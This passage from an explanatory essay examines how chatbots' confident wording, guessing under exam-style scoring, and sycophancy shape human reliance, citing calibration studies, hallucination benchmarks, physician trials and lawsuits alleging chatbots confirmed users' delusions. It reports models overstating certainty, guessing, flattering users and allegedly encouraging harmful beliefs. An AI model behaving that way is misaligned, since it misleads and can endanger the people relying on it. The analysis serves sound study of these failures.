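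These explanations can all be true at once. In the terms of the knee example, extrapolation would have pushed the adviser's figure up, a confident manner would have raised w, the weight people gave that figure, and a sceptical colleague might have lowered w.

### What the model knows and what the reader thinks it knows

Users normally can't see how sure a model is, so they have to judge from its words. Their confidence in an answer can therefore differ from the model's own. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) calls this difference the calibration gap.

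Researchers can extract the model's own confidence as a number. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For a short answer, the researchers ask the model whether its answer is true or false and record the probability it assigns to "true". In one of the paper's illustrations, the model's confidence is 0.46, while a user who has read its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95, a gap of 49 percentage points.

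Suppose an assistant tells 100 patients, "This treatment should help you." For 50 of them, its internal confidence is 90%, and 45 improve. For the other 50, its internal confidence is 50%, and 25 improve. The model's internal confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated. But every patient reads the same sentence and feels 90% sure, so the patients' confidence averages 90% while the model's averages 70%. This calibration gap of 20 points comes entirely from the second 50 patients, whose confidence is 40 points higher than the model's.

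To compare each kind of confidence with the truth, Steyvers and colleagues use the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |average confidence in bin i − accuracy in bin i|,

where nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i and N the total. The model's error here is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. The patients' answers all fall in one bin, with an error of |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2.

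The patients have also lost the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the example scores 0.74. The patients gave every answer the same confidence, so they score 0.5, which is no better than chance.

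Real readers did only slightly better. In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on this measure, while the readers scored 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' calibration error came from trusting the models too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated than the rest.

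The size of that error partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. On easier questions, the same level of trust would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy. The models' internal confidence was also somewhat too high on the multiple-choice questions. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a different experiment in which both people and four models tended to overestimate their performance on tasks that included trivia and forecasts of football games and Academy Awards.

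### "I am not sure" and the length of an answer

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and paired each level with a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, the 179 participants were less confident in "somewhat sure" answers than in "sure" ones, and least confident in "not sure" ones. A reader's belief in an answer can therefore change a good deal while the answer stays the same, which the executives' experiment could not show.

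Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the answer came with only a statement of certainty. The added length did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This supports the suggestion that detail impressed the executives, although these readers were judging answers to trivia and exam questions rather than a share they might buy.

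The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where the two already matched, such as those where a reader saw "not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In that subset, readers' confidence was closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers selected these responses afterwards, they did not test how people would react to an assistant that always spoke this way. People using such an assistant might rely on "sure" more heavily once they saw that it was usually right.

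Better-calibrated readers did not choose more accurate answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Someone who knows no physics gains little from learning that a physics answer is doubtful if the only option is to pick another letter. A patient can decline a treatment or ask a doctor, so the same warning could be more useful to her.

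Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the form of a warning affects how people respond to it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, uncertainty marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, while marks on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw marks on the relations that the answer asserted clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because the marks made it look as if someone had already checked the answer.

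*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested more general notices about risk with 500 people seeking health information. Those who saw a notice rated their trust in language models at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 among those who didn't. The notices didn't change people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the models. They may still have changed the decisions themselves, because a person can be as confident in ignoring an answer as in following it. But the result shows why a fall in trust is poor evidence that decisions have changed.

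Other cues can weaken the effect of honest wording. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support an answer. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" and then lists six sources may leave the reader more confident than if it had listed none.

### Why training can reward guessing

Models rarely use hesitant wording, even though it is effective. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which could lead people to depend on wrong answers. One likely reason for this failure is the way developers score models.

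*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student facing a hard exam question. Under ordinary marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". On 100 questions where the model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns about 20 points and saying "I don't know" earns none. Training that rewards such scores will favour a model that always answers.

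Vempala (2025), a co-author, proposed in a talk on the paper that errors should cost points while admissions of uncertainty still earn 0. If the penalty is k, a guess earns

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). This has the same form as the threshold for treatment, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of k. A penalty of 1.5 gives a threshold of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so the model would do best to answer only when it was at least as sure as the woman with the bad knee needs to be. With the same penalty, guessing on the 100 hard questions would earn 20 − 120 = −100 points.

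Ordinary marking is only one of the causes. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model makes some errors even before post-training, because it cannot learn to tell every fact from a plausible falsehood from its training text. Vempala holds that post-training then adds to the problem by damaging the model's calibration.

These arguments explain wrong answers better than they explain a confident tone. Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the tone. The first is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the model learns to write them whatever its level of confidence. This resembles OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update. The second is that, because a model writes one word after another, it may produce an answer first and then generate whatever text best supports it.

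### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include health, law and business. An October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

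wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore excludes questions the model answered correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines the other 30, it has guessed on 10 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, a rate of 25%.

The rate varies widely among leading models. On the revised test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra did. All of these companies train their models on vast amounts of text, so differences this large suggest that developers have considerable control over how readily a model guesses.

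A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore roughly 57%. A user who asks it a random question from the test will seldom get a false answer, but if the question is beyond the model's knowledge, the answer will be false more often than not, and the user will usually have no way to tell.

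A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is knowledgeable, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%.

Models can learn to guess less without losing knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from the earlier set of questions, so they don't show that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more. The best net scores have also risen, from barely above zero in November 2025 to 67 on the harder set.

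Public rankings have begun to change the incentive as well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of its overall index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. A model might know 60 of 100 answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40 instead of declining, it gains about 8 correct answers, which add 0.8 points to its index score, but it loses 5 points because its hallucination rate rises from 0% to 100%.

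The test is of limited use for judging advice. It counts wrong answers but does not measure how confident they sounded. Its questions have known answers, unlike a question about next month's share price, and nobody used the answers to make a decision.

### When caution makes advice useless

A serious objection is that an assistant could avoid most overconfidence by hedging on everything, but it would then give people little help in deciding. Of the 100 patients in the earlier example, half have a 90% chance of improving and half have a 50% chance. Suppose they all have the knee patient's benefit of 2, harm of 3 and threshold of 60%, and they understand "I'm sure" as 90% and "I'm not sure" as 50%.

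| How the assistant speaks | Patients treated | Total expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure about all 100 | 100 | +50 |
| Unsure about all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure only about the 50 with a 90% chance | 50 | +75 |

Constant hedging has the worst result here because 50 people miss a treatment that would probably help them. Constant certainty has a better result, but it leads another 50 people to take a treatment worth −0.5 to each of them. If those 50 had only a 10% chance of improving, constant certainty would have the worst result, a total of −50. In both cases, an assistant whose certainty varies with its accuracy has the best result.

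The same reasoning counts against relying on a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice appears beside both good and bad answers, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. It could still protect people from a model that is usually wrong, but it would also discourage them from using one that is usually right.

Declining to answer is a cruder remedy than stating a degree of confidence. A model trained not to answer when its confidence is below 60% would suit the woman with the bad knee but not a man with possible symptoms of malaria, for whom even a 30% chance may justify treatment. If the model gives each of them an estimated probability that its answer is correct, they can apply their own thresholds.

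Matching a model's words to its internal confidence helps only if that confidence is a good guide. On trivia and exam questions, it was a considerably better guide than readers' own judgment. The share-price forecasts that Chen and colleagues collected tended to be optimistic, so a model could report its estimate faithfully and still mislead an investor. Developers would have to compare such forecasts with later prices, across many companies and months, to know how sure the model should sound.

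## Physicians shown wrong diagnoses by a chatbot

A written patient case has a known diagnosis, so researchers can give physicians wrong advice and count how often they accept it. An executive's forecast of Nvidia's share price couldn't be checked on the day it was made. Physicians are also better able to check medical advice than almost anyone else who asks for it. In experiments, they have followed many wrong diagnoses and resisted many others. The evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret, and some of it suggests that clinicians ignore good advice too often.

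### Errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients described in six short written vignettes. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o.

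Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies errors that are subtle but clinically significant, and that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

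| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted gaps are somewhat smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. Both sets of averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the second group had no planted error. If physicians in both groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where the unadjusted difference in first-choice diagnoses would be 2 × 14.4 = 28.8 points.

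NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. If the errors affected only physicians who consulted it, the difference between the groups among those physicians was about 41 points (28.8/0.7). This is a rough estimate from a small trial, but it suggests that a physician who read a wrong recommendation was quite likely to be misled by it.

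The training did not prevent this. The trial could not show whether the training helped at all because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

### What the trial isolates

Like the experiments on personal disputes and share prices, the trial had no control group without AI. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the 11.6-point gap in reasoning scores combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. If physicians without AI would also have scored 73.3%, the wrong advice only cancelled the benefit of using ChatGPT.

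In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through complex vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). If correct advice helps this little, most of the gap in the Lahore trial would be due to harm from wrong advice. But Goh's participants had to write their own prompts, and GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so ready-made recommendations like those in Lahore might have helped them more.

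The Lahore trial varied whether the chatbot's advice was correct, but the advice was fluent in both groups. It therefore measures how much worse physicians do when they believe confident errors, but not how much of that effect is due to the confidence. NEJM Clinician describes the danger as a "fluency trap", but the trial cannot test whether fluency contributed.

Wrong advice can mislead physicians even when it lacks a language model's tone. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all of the advice in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, and wrong advice did similar harm whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

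There is better evidence that presentation matters in a broader sense. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a brief diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

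When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a list of five possible diagnoses gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. The rate was 25% to 31% for those who saw a brief answer and 30% for those who saw a step-by-step argument. Length alone does not explain the difference between the list and the argument, which were about 209 and 189 words long. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses, while an argument lets them spot a faulty step.

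However, GPT-4 produced each format separately and made different mistakes in each, and physicians may have found some mistakes more convincing than others. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 had got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step argument had no significant advantage. The formats also differed in content, not just manner. The experiment gives a reason to test how advice is laid out, but it can't show how much a confident tone contributes.

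### Corrected and spoiled answers in dermatology

Planted errors show what happens when advice is wrong, but a physician deciding whether to use an assistant also needs to know how often it is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) measured both using CORA, an assistant whose errors were not planted. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then answers and shows the passages it used. In this study, the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers.

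Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. This produced 736 pairs of initial and final answers.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. This would be a clear gain if every answer mattered equally, and it would still be a gain as long as losing a right answer did less than about 4.8 times (110/23) as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good.

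Chanda and colleagues did not include a group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering alone might explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the physicians corrected 110 of the 215 answers they first got wrong, but none of the 44 that CORA also got wrong.

To see how well the physicians judged the advice, the researchers used two rates that leave out the cases where both sides began with the right answer or both with a wrong one:

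relative AI reliance = correct advice adopted / cases where the physician was wrong and CORA right = 110/171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = own correct answers kept / cases where the physician was right and CORA wrong = 31/48 = 64.6%

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians were in between, which is why Chanda and colleagues say they did not show the indiscriminate deference usually called automation bias. They still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. (The other six spoiled answers apparently came from physicians who abandoned an answer that CORA shared.)

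Physicians would still have had a higher average accuracy if they had copied every answer from CORA. Copying would have corrected all 171 wrong answers where CORA was right and spoiled all 48 right answers where CORA was wrong, for an accuracy of (521 + 171 − 48)/736 = 87.5%. Blind trust therefore improves average accuracy whenever the assistant is more accurate than the physician, even though it removes the physician's chance to catch the assistant's mistakes.

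At these two rates, an assistant would do net harm if it were wrong in more than about 64% of these disagreements. If q is the share in which it is wrong, physicians who behaved as they did here would gain 0.643(1 − q) and lose 0.354q, so they would break even at q = 0.643/(0.643 + 0.354). For CORA, q was 48/219, or 22%. The calculation assumes that physicians would trust an assistant just as often if it made more errors, which they probably wouldn't if they noticed the errors.

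### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The overall rates don't show how much results differed depending on whether CORA's answer seemed well supported. The table splits the same cases by whether the physician judged that at least one cited passage supported the answer.

| | Apparent support | No apparent support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
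| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot when they saw no support for it. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Believing that a citation supported the chatbot's advice made them more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

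Relying on this support was reasonable. When most of the physicians rating a question found support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. The problem was the remaining answers, which were wrong even though most raters had found support for them. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Such a passage can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, like the selective clinic figures in the knee example.

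The contrast between 92.0% and 34.8% is based on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. They were told to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct, but those already inclined to change their minds may have read the passages more generously, so their doubt could explain some of the apparent effect of citations. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether adding them makes physicians' decisions safer overall.

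The test conditions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only questions for which its search had found evidence that it rated as sufficient. These made up less than half of the original set. An assistant that answered every question might have been wrong more often.

### A traffic light beside the advice

If physicians make mistakes because good and bad advice look alike, a signal that distinguishes them should help. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested such a signal. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw a two-part warning cue.

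The first part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three models rated their confidence at 100%.

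Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 50%, 70% and 75%, the average is 65% and the light is red. Ratings of 85%, 90% and 95% would average 90% and turn the light orange. A single rating of 99% is enough to prevent a green light.

Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The two trials used different models and made different comparisons, so these results don't establish that the cue reverses about half of the 14.0-point loss in the first trial.

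The trial tested both parts of the cue together, so it is unclear which one helped. The light is more likely, because it changes with the advice. In this it resembles wording matched to a model's confidence, except that most of the doubt it signals comes from other models.

The light may work less well on errors that a model makes itself than on these, which a person inserted. None of the three models rating the advice had made these errors. When a model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate it highly. One of the raters, GPT-5.1, was also rating advice that came from ChatGPT-5.1.

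A missing warning could then also do harm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI failures, but it suggests that experts can take the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong.

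### No detectable mark on physicians' notes

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that looked for deference in real consultations, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Patients were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, either alone or with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

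If specialists had copied the chatbot, their clinical notes should have looked different when a report was available. Tao and colleagues trained a program to identify whether a note came from a chatbot consultation (576 notes) or an ordinary one (300 notes). It did no better than chance (P = 0.81), scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two sets of notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

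The result is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the report wholesale, but the trial made copying difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste from it, and they spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. Physicians in the Lahore trial had over 12 minutes for each case.

The comparison also provides little evidence about how specialists respond to wrong advice. Nobody planted errors in the reports, which disagreed with the specialists' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the note. In many other cases, the specialist had left that part blank. When a specialist would have reached the chatbot's diagnosis anyway, deferring to the chatbot doesn't change the diagnosis in the note. If 5% of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists accepted half of these, only about 14 of the 576 notes would change,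 far too few to be detected by a program that looks for general differences in the text.

Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot alone, at 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41. Of the 72 specialists who found the reports useful for decisions, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. The reports may therefore have influenced how specialists reached their conclusions without changing the conclusions on average.

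### Clinicians who ignored sound warnings

In Kenya, the more visible problem was that clinicians relied too little on AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The 103 clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. About half used an assistant based on GPT-4o that read their entries in the medical record and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant it had found a critical problem with the entry.

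A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of these cases. Only 4.2% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so following every alert blindly would have been much less dangerous here than disregarding them.

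The assistant improved the clinicians' notes and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, which affected 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

Timing is one likely reason for the difference from the Lahore trial. The Kenyan clinicians had already written down their own view when the assistant flagged a problem, and accepting a red alert meant admitting a mistake in the middle of a busy clinic. The Lahore physicians could read a recommendation before settling on a view. But the dermatologists also committed to an answer first and still adopted most of CORA's correct answers, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

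### Why practice may differ from vignettes

The experiments contained far more errors than a physician would normally expect. Half of the recommendations in the Lahore trial's second group were wrong by design. If a wrong recommendation lowers the chance of a correct first diagnosis by 28.8 points, as estimated above, errors in 5% of cases would lower it by an average of 0.05 × 28.8 = 1.4 points. Correct advice in the other 95% could easily make up for that average loss, but patients in the 5% would still see their chance fall by the full 28.8 points. Physicians might also check less carefully if they had not seen an error for weeks.

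Vignettes also lack many of the safeguards that protect real patients. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. In a real consultation, a physician can ask another question, repeat an examination or order a test that might expose a wrong diagnosis, and the patient can come back if a treatment fails.

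Physicians probably defer to chatbots more in practice than in vignette studies, partly because the studies give them time to check answers and clinics often do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The report adds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

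Long-term use of AI could also weaken the skill physicians need to notice its errors. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the tool. The comparison covered only the three months before and after the tool's introduction and was not randomised, so changes in the patients could explain the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a physician who could reject a chatbot's wrong diagnosis today might be less able to do so after years of accepting its correct ones.

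## Long conversations that confirm delusional beliefs

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Someone who suspects a relative of spying and discusses the suspicion with a chatbot night after night may have no outside check on its answers, unlike a physician who can order another test when they doubt a chatbot's diagnosis. Since 2025, several families have blamed chatbots for confirming false beliefs before a suicide or a killing. Journalists call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

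### Three cases

Police say that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT's role in the deaths is still an allegation. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, claiming that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her.

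Soelberg's own estate sued separately about three weeks later, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a summary by the estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, dates the decline in his mental health to 2018, years before ChatGPT existed. The lawyers claim that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and later suggested new ones, which would go beyond sycophancy.

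OpenAI had responded to such concerns before either suit. In October 2025, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. It later tried and failed to stop the suit by Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

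In February 2026, a California judge ordered that the suit by Adams's estate be coordinated with other cases arising from GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering April 2025 update (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The judge found that the cases raise common questions, not that the allegations are true. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates its users.

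In the second case, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, killed himself after about two months of conversations with Google's Gemini. His father alleges in a lawsuit that Gemini drew Gavalas into escalating delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and return to the delusion in the next. The father filed the case in federal court in California on March 4, 2026. Google had not filed an answer as of April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026).

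Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, from reporting in The New York Times. Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025, and within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he increased his drug use and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Allan Brooks, another user, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling into delusion anyway.

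### How a suspicion grows over several turns

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone could produce such a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, the user gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. Suppose the user is a man who wonders whether his neighbour is watching him, and the neighbour is not.

At each turn, the man states one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to his confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two facts about the day and mentions one of them. The man then updates his belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random and reported it truthfully. In the model, each fact looks suspicious with probability 3/5 if the neighbour is watching and 2/5 if not. A suspicious fact multiplies his odds that the neighbour is watching by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and an innocent one divides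 them by 1.5.

An impartial chatbot mentions a suspicious fact 40% of the time, whatever the man believes, so in the long run he hears more innocent facts than suspicious ones. A sycophantic chatbot mentions whatever best supports the view he has just voiced. If it can invent facts, it can always support that view, and the chance that he hears something suspicious equals his current belief, b.

A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts has less room. When he voices the suspicion, it can support him unless both facts are innocent, a chance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When he voices the opposite view, it mentions a suspicious fact only if both are suspicious, a chance of 0.4² = 0.16. Overall, the chance of a suspicious fact is

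0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b.

The table follows the man through four turns in which he happens to hear a suspicious fact each time.

| Turn | Belief before | Chance of a suspicious fact: impartial | Sycophantic, truthful | Sycophantic, free to invent | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 40% | 49% | 69% | 77% |
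| 4 | 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% | 84% |

On the first turn, the truthful sycophant is no more dangerous than the impartial chatbot. But as the man's belief rises, he voices the suspicion more often, so the chatbot supports it more often. Once his belief passes about 71%, he is more likely to hear a suspicious fact than an innocent one, and his belief tends to move further from the truth. Three suspicious facts in a row are enough to take him past that point. He reaches 99% when he has heard twelve more suspicious facts than innocent ones. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral, because a person that sure might act on the belief.

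One study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 turns at each level of sycophancy, defined as the share of replies the chatbot chooses to please the user. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic delusional spirals were very rare. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, half of the simulated users spiralled. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with no sycophancy. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's view, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at the same level, so the feedback between user and chatbot adds to the harm done by the falsehoods themselves.

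Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common, but selected truths could still mislead the user, as in the number-rule experiment.

### When the user knows

Chandra and colleagues then made the user aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic. He does not know how often it is, so he estimates this as the conversation goes on.

Such a user can give less weight to what a chatbot tells him. Suppose he shares his suspicion with one he knows is truthful but always sycophantic, and it mentions a suspicious fact. It would have found such a fact 84% of the time if the neighbour were watching and 64% of the time if not. His odds should therefore rise by a factor of 0.84/0.64 = 1.31 instead of 1.5, which takes him from 50% to 57%. If the chatbot mentions only something innocent, it found no suspicious fact, and his belief should fall to 31%.

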